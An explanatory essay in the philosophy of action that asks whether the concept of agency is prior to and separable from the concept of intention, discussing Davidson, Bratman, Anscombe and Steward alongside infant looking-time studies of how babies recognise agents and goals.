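# Whether the concept of agency comes before the concept of intention and can stand without it

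## Agents, actions, intentions and what it means for one concept to come first

In the philosophy of action, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to, and an intention is a state of being set on doing something. Philosophers disagree about which idea is more basic. Since the middle of the twentieth century, much of the field has explained agents in terms of intentional action, meaning action done on purpose, and intentional action in terms of intentions. On a rival view, people learn what an agent is before they learn what an intention is, the idea of an agent is simpler, and any account of intention presupposes it. Part of the evidence comes from experiments with infants, and the dispute bears on which animals and artificial systems count as agents.

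Suppose a baby watches a hand reach over a low wall and grasp a ball on the far side. An adult would see someone fetching a ball. To see the same thing, the baby has to do more than follow a hand-shaped patch along a curve. She might see the movement as aimed at the ball. She might also see that somebody is making it, and might even credit them with a state of mind, such as having decided to get the ball. An infant could perhaps see the reach as aimed at the ball and have no idea that people make plans.

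### The looking-time method

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists infer what infants expect from how long they look at events. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. In the looking-time method, experimenters show infants a scene and compare how long they look at two continuations. If infants look reliably longer at one, the experimenters conclude that the infants expected the other.

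The reach over the wall comes from an experiment, one version of which the psychologists Amanda Brandone and Henry Wellman published in 2009. The philosopher Yair Levy describes it in *The Priority of Intentional Action*. Infants first watched a hand reach over a barrier towards a ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the hand reached for the ball again, either straight or along the same arc as before. Eight-month-olds who had seen the first reach succeed looked longer at the arc. With the barrier gone, the arc is a detour, which should surprise only an observer who expects the hand to take a short path to the ball.

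An infant may look longer at an arm moving in a curve simply because the movement is interesting to watch. To control for this, experimenters habituate the infant by repeating the curved reach until looking time has fallen by a preset proportion, and then run the test. By that point, the straight reach is new, so an infant who responded only to novelty would look longer at it.

Habituation does not settle how the infant understands what she sees. The looking times are consistent with her taking the ball to be the goal of the reach, or with her thinking that the person wants the ball. They might also be consistent with her having learned only a rule about paths, such as that things go straight when nothing is in the way. To choose among these interpretations, psychologists compare many experiments that differ in small ways. They also need to state each interpretation clearly, which is difficult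 because the terms are ambiguous.

### Agents and actions

In one very broad sense, agents are everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of a fire, which is active with respect to the log it burns. Philosophers of action usually mean something narrower. The encyclopedia's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Ferrero, in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* (2022), uses "agency" for the capacity itself, which a person keeps while unconscious. Both usages are common. A person whose arm jerks in a spasm is still an agent in the sense that she has the capacity to act, but she is not the agent of that movement.

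An action is something an agent does. If a gust of wind knocks you over, your fall is something that happens to you, and getting up again is something you do. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise your arm. Many philosophers have answered that a mental cause is left, such as a desire or an intention. Others reject the subtraction because they doubt that raising an arm divides into a bodily movement and something else.

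These definitions are circular, because they explain agents in terms of acting and acting in terms of agents. Ferrero thinks this is unavoidable at the start of an inquiry, because quick definitions of agency tend to be either uninformative or too broad. For example, if agency were the capacity to make things happen, vinegar would have it, since it curdles milk. The circular definitions at least identify which cases people are arguing about.

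Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour organised to reach an outcome, whether or not any mind represents that outcome. Its marks, according to Ferrero, include adjusting when something gets in the way, persisting for a while despite obstacles, and stopping once the outcome is reached. Some things that most people would not call agents also behave this way. Levy's examples are a sunflower tracking the sun and a heat-seeking missile. Ferrero leaves open whether a pattern of outward behaviour is enough for having a goal, or whether the goal must also be represented internally.

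Intentional action is action done on purpose, whether or not the agent planned it beforehand. If someone steps back to admire a painting and treads on a stranger's foot, she steps back intentionally. She treads on the foot unintentionally, but it is still something she did. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who shaped the modern debate, held that treading on the foot counts as her action because she was doing something else on purpose, namely stepping back. Philosophers call this view the standard conception of action.

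### Three uses of "intention", and intentionality

Philosophers usually understand an intention as a commitment to a plan, which is more than a desire. Someone can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them without intending to see one. She intends to go once she has settled on going. Michael Bratman developed this view most fully in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his account, people who intend to do something resist reconsidering it, try to make it fit their other plans, and take it as settled when they decide what else to do.

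The word "intention" has more than one use. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, introduced the subject under three headings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry still organises the field around them. Suppose a father decides at breakfast to fetch the ball from behind the garden wall after lunch. All morning he has a prior intention, one formed before the action. After lunch he leans over the wall to get the ball, and getting the ball is then his intention-in-action, the intention with which he is acting. He is also leaning over the wall intentionally, or on purpose.

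A prior intention and an intentional action can each occur without the other. If a telephone call keeps the father indoors all day, he had a prior intention but never acted on it. If he waves to a neighbour on impulse, he waves intentionally with no prior intention. John Searle distinguished intention-in-action from prior intention partly to allow for such impulsive actions.

In a harder case, a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping, with no wish to harm anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, he poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend to poison them. Anscombe, who invented the example, did not count the poisoning as intentional. She defined intentional actions by the kind of answer an agent can give when asked why he is doing them, and "I was only doing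 my job" is not that kind of answer to the question of why he is poisoning the household.

Anscombe nonetheless warned against concluding that "intention" is simply ambiguous, and most philosophers since have looked for what unites its uses. But whether a claim about priority is plausible can depend on which use is meant. Levy argues that children grasp intentional action before they grasp intention, by which he means prior intention. An intention-in-action is so close to the action that it is hard to tell evidence that a child grasps one from evidence that she grasps the other. Levy also sets aside a thin use of "intention" in which the word means only the goal of an action.

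Philosophers of mind use the technical term "intentionality" in yet another sense, for the way mental states are about things. A belief that the ball is behind the wall has intentionality because it is about the ball, but a person can hold this belief without intending anything. The belief is also a propositional attitude, a mental state whose content a "that" clause can express. Philosophers dispute whether intentions are propositional attitudes, because people mostly intend *to do* things. "I intend that I go home" sounds like a policy of going home, and does not mean the same as "I intend to go home".

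"Intentional" can mean either done on purpose or about something. Careful writers switch between the two senses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency does so within a few pages. Ferrero points out that the phrase "intentional agent" is also ambiguous. It can mean an agent whose behaviour is purposive, as many animals' behaviour is, or one who understands goals as goals, makes plans and can give reasons. So when a psychologist writes that infants see moving shapes as intentional, it takes some work to find out which sense she means.

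### Kinds of priority

"Agency comes before intention" can mean at least three things. A concept has developmental priority over another if people acquire it earlier. It has conceptual priority if grasping the other concept depends on grasping it, and not the reverse. Levy's minimum condition for conceptual priority is that anyone able to recognise the second thing must be able to recognise the first, but someone can recognise the first without being able to recognise the second. Metaphysical priority concerns the things themselves rather than anyone's grasp of them. One thing is metaphysically prior to another if the second exists, or is what it is, because of the first, and not the reverse.

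Developmental, metaphysical and conceptual priority can diverge, as water and hydrogen show. Children know what water is years before they hear of hydrogen, so the concept of water has developmental priority. But hydrogen can exist without water, while water cannot exist without hydrogen, so hydrogen has metaphysical priority, the opposite of what the order of learning would suggest. Neither concept seems to have conceptual priority, since people recognised water for thousands of years before there was any chemistry, and a student can learn that hydrogen is the element with one proton without thinking about water.

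*Ontological Dependence and Grounding in Aristotle* (Corkum, 2016) repeats other philosophers' point that water depends on hydrogen and oxygen for its existence, but the mere existence of hydrogen and oxygen does not explain why there is water. Similarly, intentions may require agents even if explaining intentions takes much more than agents.

Agents might come first even if every agent had intentions and every intention had an agent. An older approach held that one thing depends on another if and only if it could not exist without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* entry sets out a counterexample from Kit Fine, about the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, yet the dependence seems to run one way, because having Socrates as its member makes the set what it is, whereas belonging to a set is no part of what it is to be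 Socrates. Whether agents come first would likewise depend on whether one has to mention intentions to say what an agent is, and agents to say what an intention is.

### Separability

Two concepts are separable if one can apply, or be understood, without the other. Sometimes this holds in only one direction. For example, some roads have no traffic jams, but every traffic jam is on a road, and a child can understand what a road is before she has heard of a traffic jam. Corkum relates that Aristotle explained one kind of priority in these terms, on which things are prior if they can be without others that cannot be without them.

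The concept of agency can *apply* without the concept of intention if there are agents that intend nothing. Spiders might be an example, or people acting out of habit. Whether people can *understand* agency without understanding intention is a separate question. Even if every creature that acts also made plans, a child could still pick out agents without thinking of plans, just as people picked out water without thinking of hydrogen. Equally, finding an agent that intends nothing would not show that anyone can understand agency without understanding intention. We might recognise the spider as an agent only because it resembles creatures that do have intentions.

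### The possible positions

Philosophers have five main options for which concept comes first. Bratman starts from intention, Helen Steward from the concept of an agent, and Levy from intentional action. On the other two options, none of these concepts comes first.

| Position | Order among the concepts | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Intention first | Intention explains intentional action, and intentional action explains agency | Bratman |
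| Agency first | Any account of intention presupposes the idea of an agent | Steward |
| Intentional action first | Grasping intention depends on grasping intentional action | Levy |
| Neither first, because each needs the other | Nobody can grasp one without the other | Anscombe, on one reading |
| Neither first, because they are independent | People can grasp each without the other | None named |

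Anscombe's place in the table is uncertain. She argued that if people only ever answered "for no particular reason" when asked why they were doing something, there would be no such thing as intentional action. This suggests that intentional action in general needs the further intentions with which people act, and so that neither idea can do without the other. But Levy mentions her as a possible early source of the view that intentional action comes first. He dismisses the view that the two ideas are independent, and names nobody who holds it.

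Some of these positions are compatible because they compare different pairs of concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes a modest project from an ambitious one. The modest project is to explain what more is needed, given that I am raising my arm, for me to be raising it intentionally. A philosopher can answer "an intention", and so put intention before intentional action, without explaining what it is for someone to do something. That philosopher could agree with Steward that agency comes first. The ambitious project is to explain action itself in terms of events that are nobody's doing, such as a mental state causing an arm to rise. If it succeeds, action can be explained without first assuming the concept of an agent.

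## The view that intention comes first

Philosophers who take on the ambitious project usually start from the standard conception of action. Applied to agents, it amounts to a short argument:

1. An event is an action only if it is intentional under some description.
2. A being is an agent only if it can act intentionally.
3. So to understand what an agent is, one has to understand what it is to act intentionally.

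The words "under some description" allow for things people do by accident. In a 1971 paper that he later collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson compared three ways of spilling coffee. Someone may tip her cup on purpose, knowing that it holds coffee. She may tip it on purpose believing that it holds tea. She then spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still something she does, because she empties the cup on purpose, and emptying the cup and spilling the coffee are the same event. Or somebody may jog her hand, in which case she does nothing on purpose and is not the agent of the spill. Davidson treated mistakes the same way. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but a person who misreads a sign is reading it on purpose.

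The claim about agents follows from the claim about events, given that an agent is a being that can act. Some philosophers therefore attack the claim about events. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and Their Actions*, hold that some human actions are not intentional under any description, and that some agents are inanimate.

Someone can accept both premises without accepting the conclusion. Every action might be intentional under some description, but people could still understand what an action is without the idea of intentional action, just as they can understand what water is without the idea of hydrogen. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add that an event is an action because it is intentional under some description.

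### The burglar and the light switch

Suppose a woman comes home, flips a switch and turns on the light. The light alerts a burglar in the house to her return. She did not know he was there, so she did not alert him intentionally. Is alerting him still one of her actions?

Davidson, who introduced the example in 1963 with a prowler, thought that alerting the burglar is an action, because she performs only one action and "alerting the burglar" is one of its descriptions. The action is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light" but unintentional under "alerting the burglar", which picks it out by an effect she did not foresee. He argued against counting several actions with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, although the king is still alive, so the killing cannot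 be a further action.

Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counted differently. For him, flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are three acts, because they are acts of three different types. They form a series in which each act *generates* the next, which means roughly that the woman does the later act by doing the earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* lists Goldman's four kinds of generation:

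- In causal generation, an act has an effect, as when flipping the switch makes the light go on and so generates turning on the light.
- In conventional generation, a rule or custom gives an act its significance, as when shaking one's head generates refusing a nomination.
- In simple generation, the circumstances are enough, as when refusing the nomination generates breaking a tradition because nobody has refused before.
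- In augmentation generation, the further act is the same thing done in a particular manner, as when flipping the switch generates flipping it quickly.

On this account, alerting the burglar is the woman's action because an intentional act of hers, turning on the light, generated it.

People foresee some effects of their actions without aiming at them. Ferrero, in a chapter on Davidson's view of intention, imagines an electrician who flips a switch only to test a circuit. She knows that the room will light up and does not care. It is unclear whether she lights the room intentionally. The standard conception can leave this undecided, because she flips the switch intentionally, and that is enough to make lighting the room her action.

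The two accounts support different claims about priority. If Goldman is right, some actions exist only because of other, intentional ones, so the intentional ones are metaphysically prior. Davidson could not say this about the woman and the burglar, because on his view only one action took place. He denied that there is a class of intentional actions, since the same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another.

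On Davidson's account, whether the woman alerted the burglar *intentionally* depends on how one describes what she did, but whether she is the agent of that event does not. He took this as a hint that the concept of agency is simpler or more basic than the concept of intention, which favours the rival view, and he looked for a mark of agency that could be stated without mentioning intention.

He tried to explain agency through causation. People get the credit or blame for the effects of what they do. A naval officer who presses a button to order tea, but instead fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, has therefore sunk the ship, while an officer thrown against the same button by a wave has not. But this test works only if we already know that pressing the button was the officer's action.

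Davidson then considered the idea that an agent directly causes her most basic actions, such as moving a finger. If her causing the movement is a separate event and is itself an action, then moving the finger was not her most basic action. If it is a separate event but not an action, then the explanation of agency rests on something that is not a doing. If it is not a separate event, then "she caused the movement" tells us no more than "she was the agent of the movement". Davidson gave up the search, concluding that he had found no analysis of agency that does not use the concept of intention. This is a weaker conclusion than that no such analysis exists.

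### The standard theory as a further step

The standard conception leaves open what it is to act intentionally. Anscombe and Davidson both accepted it but explained intentional action differently. The standard theory grew out of Davidson's account, on which people act intentionally when certain of their mental states cause their movements in the right way.

In his 1963 paper, Davidson argued that when someone acts for a reason, she has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. For example, a woman who flips a switch may want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called this pair of attitude and belief a *primary reason*. It shows what the agent saw in the action, and he claimed that it also causes the action.

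Davidson's main argument was that a person can have a reason, and do what the reason favours, without doing it *for* that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which Gus also sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes because he wants the haircut. Davidson asked what "because" means in such cases, if not that the desire caused the action.

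Some philosophers who reject mental causes answer that the difference lies in what Larry would have done in other circumstances. Perhaps he would have gone for a haircut even if Gus had run out of soda, but would not have gone for the soda alone. They take such facts to reflect the purpose of his trip, and deny that the facts depend on a causal link between a desire and a movement. Whether or not this answer works, it is consistent with the standard conception, so an objection to mental causes is not by itself an objection to understanding agency through intentional action.

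### From desires to plans

In his 1963 paper, Davidson explained actions by beliefs and desires and denied that the word "intention" names a state of mind at all, so intention did not really come first. On this early view, saying that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes his churchgoing more fully, by giving his reason for it.

Davidson changed his mind in a later paper, "Intending" (1978), because people can intend things they never do. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer. There is then no action for the phrase "the intention" to redescribe, so the intention has to be a state of some kind. If she does start nailing boards together, that state presumably persists.

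Davidson concluded that an intention is an "all-out" judgement that an action is desirable, in the light of all the person's reasons and what she expects to happen. He argued that an intention is not a promise to oneself, since someone who merely changes her mind owes herself no apology. Nor is it a belief about what one will do, since a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may intend to make ten while doubting that he will succeed. It also differs from an ordinary desire. To want something sweet is to see eating it as good *in so far as* it is sweet, and a person can feel that way about a sweet that she knows is poisoned. Davidson later wrote that he had once taken acting with an intention to be the basic notion, but had come to think that acting with an intention and acting intentionally both depend on intending.

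Bratman agreed that intentions are distinct states, but not that they are judgements of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action uses an example to illustrate the difficulty with treating them as such judgements. Someone judges holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally desirable, but she can take only one and settles on Daytona Beach. She now intends to go there, although her judgement about the two places has not changed.

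Once someone has decided on a trip, she can stop deliberating about whether to go, which matters because people have limited time and attention. She must then decide such things as how long to stay and which hotel to book, because she cannot carry out the intention without taking the means to it. Friends can arrange to meet her there because intentions, unlike desires, have to fit together and resist reconsideration. When the day comes, the intention also controls what she does, whereas a mere wish for sunshine would not.

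Bratman counts general policies, such as exercising once a week, as intentions too. Richard Holton adds resolutions, which people form to resist temptations they expect to feel later. Davidson's typical examples were short actions such as flicking a switch, whereas philosophers have found plans indispensable mainly for projects that last weeks or years. Many philosophers who accept the standard theory now place an intention between the belief-desire pair and the movement.

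The change makes the standard theory more plausible for adults but harder to apply to simpler creatures. It is easier to believe that a one-year-old wants a ball than that she has settled on a plan to get it and will fit her other plans around it.

### Creatures without language

Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) contains an argument that excludes infants and animals even on the belief-desire version. It starts from the claim that beliefs come only in large sets. Davidson doubted that anything could believe of an object that it is a tree without having many other beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow and burn. If a dog chases a cat, sees it disappear up an oak and barks at the foot of the tree, we naturally say that the dog believes the cat went up that tree, but nothing in its behaviour seems to show that it has these other beliefs.

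Davidson did not think this was decisive, since a clever enough animal might show a rich pattern of behaviour. So he added that a creature must have the concept of a belief to have beliefs. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I am surprised, and in his view being surprised involves realising that what I believed was false. This requires a grasp of the difference between how things are and how I took them to be. Davidson held that creatures come to grasp this difference by communicating with others about a world they share. He concluded that only creatures with a language have beliefs, but admitted he could not prove that communication is the only way to grasp the difference.

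Combined with the standard theory, this argument implies that a baby who cannot yet understand or use language does nothing intentionally when she reaches for a rattle, because she has no beliefs or desires of the required kind to cause the reach. If the standard conception is added, she does not act at all and is not yet an agent. The same goes for a cat stalking a bird. The argument would also imply that the eight-month-olds who looked longer at the curved reach had no beliefs about the hand, so psychologists would have to describe what the infants expected in some other way.

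Most people will find it easier to reject one of the premises than to accept that a cat stalking a bird is doing nothing. The step from surprise to the concept of belief looks weak, because a creature might register that something is not as it expected, and adjust, without thinking of its earlier state as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency reports a more permissive test, on which we may credit an animal with beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Even this test can be hard to apply, because a drive, which need not represent anything, sometimes explains the behaviour just as well.

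Lilian O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, shows how a defender might set less demanding conditions for agency. She suggests that an intentional agent must be able to get round obstacles, revise information rationally, have desires, and restrain those desires. A bee that kept flying at nectar behind an impassable barrier would not qualify. A cat that gives up on a pigeon when a dog appears, and waits for the dog to leave, might qualify even if it never thinks of the dog as a *reason* to retreat. But the "intentional states" O'Brien requires are states about something, such as beliefs and desires, so her cat need not have intentions in Bratman's sense. A defender who follows her can count some animals as agents, but then agency no longer depends on commitments to plans.

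### Causing a movement "in the right way"

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the man falls. He did not let go on purpose, but the desire and belief that caused the movement are the same ones that would have explained it if he had.

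Davidson published this case in 1973 as a problem for his own theory. It is a *deviant causal chain*, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way. Adding an intention does not help, since forming the intention to let go might be what unnerves the climber. The standard theory therefore requires that mental states cause the movement "in the right way", but Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is.

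In a related case that is easier to handle, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally but did not kill intentionally. Many philosophers explain this by saying that an intentional killing has to happen roughly as the agent planned, and the man's plan did not involve pigs. This explanation does not obviously work for the climber, because the causal chain in his case goes wrong before he has done anything.

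Myles Brand and Alfred Mele propose that the intention must be the immediate cause of the movement. In the climber's case, an attack of nerves comes between the two. But in ordinary action too, events such as signals in the brain and along the nerves come between an intention and the movement of a hand. The proposal has to allow these events and exclude the attack of nerves. If the permitted events are those through which people control their hands, the account already uses the idea of control.

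Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop looked instead at how the movement would have varied under different conditions. When someone lets go of a rope on purpose, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. She would also have adjusted to new information, for example by opening her fingers wider if the rope had turned out sticky. The unnerved climber's hands would have slackened in much the same way regardless. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about timing. He held that a movement must be under guidance while it is happening to count as action, and that the right kind of beginning is not enough.

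These conditions are promising because one can state them without mentioning agents. An engineer could describe the feedback in the same terms she uses for a thermostat. However, the conditions may count some movements as a person's actions when they are not. Suppose a surgeon reads a paralysed climber's intentions from a brain scan and works his muscles by remote control, always matching the movement to the intention. The movements vary with the climber's intentions exactly as the conditions require, but it is at least doubtful whether he is moving his hands. A defender could exclude the case by saying that the causal chain must not pass through the choices of another *agent*, but that is the concept she set out to explain. If she says instead that the chain must stay within one nervous system, she wrongly excludes people who act with a robotic arm.

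No solution has won general agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, and some philosophers doubt that there is one. Someone may yet find a description of the feedback that sorts the cases correctly, so the failure so far does not prove that the idea of an agent's control is indispensable. But if it is indispensable, the ambitious project fails, because it was meant to build action out of events that are nobody's doing. The standard conception could survive, but only if we understand control itself through intentional action, in which case neither idea would come first.

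Ferrero argues that the problem need not defeat Davidson's position. Davidson never expected to define the mental in purely causal terms, so he could accept that the difference between the right way and the wrong way depends on rationality as well as causation. Other defenders reply that rival theories of intentional action face parallel problems.

### How much the theory covers

Defenders have also had to answer David Velleman's complaint that the causal story leaves out the agent, and to say which agents the theory is about. If it covers all agents, a single creature that acts without beliefs, desires or intentions refutes it, and some philosophers think that even bacteria act in a minimal sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency therefore recommends a more modest reading, on which the standard theory explains one central kind of agency. This kind consists of intentional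 action and the unintentional action that derives from it, such as alerting the burglar. Simpler kinds may also exist.

The modest reading also helps with an objection from Sims (2019), which Markus Schlosser discusses in the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Sims argues that a simple mental mechanism disposes people to treat agents as a distinct kind of thing, and that the adult concept of an agent refers to whatever that mechanism picks out. If so, the standard theory is wrong about what "agent" means. Schlosser replies that the theory can be about what intentional agency consists in rather than about meaning, and that philosophers can revise it in the light of evidence, as they would a theory of what water is made of.

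This is a good defence of the standard theory, but it gives up most of what the standard conception claimed. If some agents cannot act intentionally, the premise that every agent can act intentionally is false. If "agent" gets its meaning from something other than intentional action, people can understand what an agent is without understanding intentional action. A defender of the modest reading can still say that intention explains what is distinctive about people who make plans and act for reasons, but she then needs a separate account of what they have in common with simpler agents. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that starting from intentional agency makes such an account difficult to give.

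## How infants pick out agents

Roberta Golinkoff proposed in *Infant Social Cognition* (1983) that infants first have a concept of a doer and only later a concept of acting intentionally. Diane Poulin-Dubois and Thomas Shultz put this order into the title of a 1988 chapter, "From agency to intentionality". If infants recognise agents before they know anything about plans, philosophers may have a simpler idea of an agent to start from.

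In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) uses the proposal in a philosophical argument. She reports that, according to most psychologists, children do not begin to credit others with full-blown propositional attitudes, such as beliefs, until at least halfway through their second year. Well before that, infants distinguish animate things from inanimate ones and notice when behaviour has a goal. Steward takes this to support the view that people acquire a basic concept of agency before any concept of belief. If so, we could call many animals agents without first settling whether they have beliefs.

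Psychologists use the word "agent" in several ways. In *A Theory of Agency*, Leslie uses "Agent", with a capital letter, for an enduring type of object, so a person remains an Agent even when she is the passive victim of an event. Leslie sets aside the broad sense in which a stone that breaks a window is an agent. Other psychologists mean anything that moves by itself, or anything that pursues goals. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for things with mental states. Recognising an agent in their sense requires some idea of a mind, so infants who recognised agents would already be part of the way to the idea of intention.

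### Motion with and without contact

A ball moves another ball by hitting it, but a person can make someone turn round by calling her name. Spelke (1994) argues that young infants reason about inanimate objects in accord with a principle of contact: objects affect one another's motion if and only if they touch. In *Infants' Expectations about the Motion of Animate versus Inanimate Objects*, Amanda Woodward, Ann Phillips and Elizabeth Spelke asked whether seven-month-olds apply the same principle to people.

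Steward describes the version that the three psychologists published in 1995. Infants watched a film in which one large, brightly coloured object moved towards another, which then moved off. They looked longer when the first object stopped a little short of the second than when the two touched. The difference disappeared when people made the same movements. The infants apparently expected objects, but not people, to need contact before moving off.

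The absence of an effect for people is weak evidence about what infants expect. They may have thought that people can move themselves, or they may have had no particular expectation. *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects* (2017) reviews a different experiment that gives more positive evidence. Seven-month-olds saw a ball and a toy animal lying still and apart, then joined together and moving irregularly, and finally lying still and apart again. They looked at the animal longer at the end than at the start, as if they were waiting for it to move. Nothing in the joint motion itself showed which of the two was causing it.

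Infants also form expectations about causes they cannot see. Molina (2004) reported that six-month-olds worked out whether a hidden thing was a person or a ball from whether someone set it in motion by speaking to it or by shaking it. Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and Susan Carey (2005) showed infants of ten and twelve months a beanbag flying out from behind a screen. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) reports that infants who see an inanimate object fly out expect to find a hand behind the screen, but not another inanimate object. They have no such expectation when the flying object has fur, eyes and legs.

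In the beanbag experiment, the infants seem to have inferred an agent they had not seen. It is less clear how they knew that the furry object needed no thrower. They had seen it move by itself beforehand, but Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) point out in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* that it also had fur and a face. The infants may have relied on its looks. They may also have expected a hand simply because thrown things usually come from hands.

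It is also doubtful whether sensitivity to contact has anything to do with self-motion. In *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, Schlottmann, Cole and colleagues (2013) showed children aged three to seven animations of two squares. If the first square touched the second before it moved off, children mostly matched the event to a picture of someone kicking a ball. If the second square moved off before the first reached it, they mostly chose a picture of a chase. The usual explanation is that children see a chase because they infer that the second square started by itself, but these children did not seem to make that inference. If they had, hiding the start of the square's movement should have weakened the impression, since the squares might have touched out of sight. Schlottmann and her colleagues suggest that seeing a chase may be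 an automatic reaction to a particular pattern of movement. The seven-month-olds' looking times could have a similar explanation.

### What the early concept might contain

David Premack based his account on self-motion. In *The infant's theory of self-propelled objects* (Premack, 1990), he suggests that infants divide the world into objects that can start, stop and change course on their own and objects that cannot. In his account, infants see causation when one object knocks another into motion, and intention when a self-propelled object changes its motion unaided. Both perceptions are "hard-wired" and don't require long experience of how things move.

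Premack's account therefore does not fit the slogan "from agency to intentionality", because his infants see intention as soon as they see a self-mover. But he uses "intention" in a very weak sense. An infant who sees one ball moving by itself perceives its movement as intentional without yet perceiving a goal. To perceive a goal, she has to see two self-movers related in a special way. For example, if two balls bounced together until one got stuck in a hole and the other freed it, Premack expected infants to perceive the second ball as having the goal of affecting the first. He and his colleagues tested this idea on young children rather than infants, with mixed results among the older ones. Since an "intention" without a goal is much less than a commitment to a plan, Premack's account gives no reason to think that infants understand intentions in that stronger sense.

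Rochel Gelman proposed that infants learn about animate things using two rough causal principles. The *innards principle* is that certain natural objects move because of something inside them. The *external-agent principle* is that other objects move only when something outside them supplies the force. The innards principle does not specify what is inside, and children fill this in later as they learn about blood, bones or batteries.

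Later experiments fit the idea that children can think a self-moving thing has something inside without thinking that it has a mind. Kominsky, Shafto and Bonawitz (2021), in *There's something inside*, cite evidence that infants of eight to ten months look longer when a furry thing that moved by itself turns out to be hollow. They then showed 92 children, mostly four-year-olds, one puppet that seemed to move by itself and another that a person pushed. For each puppet, the children chose between "X-rays" that showed it empty, with biological insides, or with clockwork. They chose "empty" 20 times for the self-moving puppet and 31 times for the pushed one. The remaining answers showed no clear preference for biology or clockwork, although 45 of the same children gave a sheep biological insides, more than chance would predict. The difference between the puppets only just reached statistical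 significance, and most children thought that even the pushed puppet had something inside.

Leslie's account has more structure. He divides the concept of an Agent into three layers, with a separate mental mechanism for each, and each mechanism supplies the next with its input:

- Mechanically, an Agent has its own renewable source of what Leslie calls FORCE. This is not the physicist's force but a primitive notion of something that moving objects carry and pass on when they touch. Ordinary objects have to get it from outside.
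- Actionally, an Agent pursues goals and reacts to what it perceives. The goal lies some way off in time and the thing perceived lies some way off in space, so a mechanism that tracks contact cannot handle either.
- Cognitively, an Agent takes attitudes towards the truth of propositions. If John jumps into a shop doorway because he wrongly thinks it is raining, the rain cannot explain why he jumped, since there is none, but his belief can.

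A 1987 experiment by Leslie and Stephanie Keeble supports the mechanical layer. Six-month-olds watched a film in which one object hit another and set it off at once, or a film in which the second object moved only after a short delay. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters ran the same film backwards. This changed the directions of movement equally in both films, but it swapped the pusher and the pushed object only in the film without a delay. The infants who had watched that film regained more interest, so six-month-olds seem to see which object is doing the pushing. Leslie does not count that object as an Agent, since a billiard ball can push another ball without having any source of FORCE of its own. His evidence for mechanical Agents comes from other experiments, in which infants attended to whether a hand was touching an object that moved with it, but not to whether two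 ordinary objects that moved together were touching.

Leslie dates the second layer to the first year, probably the second half, when infants refuse food, ask for things by reaching, and begin to follow other people's gaze. The clearest early sign of the third layer is pretending, which begins in the second half of the second year. Steward emphasizes this gap. She reports Leslie's view that "acting to bring about" a result is not an attitude to a proposition, so an infant at the second layer could understand agents and their goals without understanding beliefs. Leslie also cites evidence that children with autism have particular difficulty with the third layer, while the second is relatively intact. If so, the second layer can work in older children even when the third is impaired. But none of the three layers is an understanding that people settle on plans, so the model gives no age at which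 a child acquires the concept of intention.

Spelke includes goals in the concept of agency from the beginning. She holds that people have a few *core systems*, sets of concepts and expectations that appear in infancy and persist into adulthood, and that one of these systems represents agents. Kinzler (2017) lists the marks of an agent as goal-directedness, efficiency, contingency, reciprocity and gaze direction. Contingency here means that one thing's behaviour depends on another's, as when two people take turns in a conversation. Self-movement is not on the list, so this account and Premack's predict different results when an object moves by itself but shows no sign of pursuing anything.

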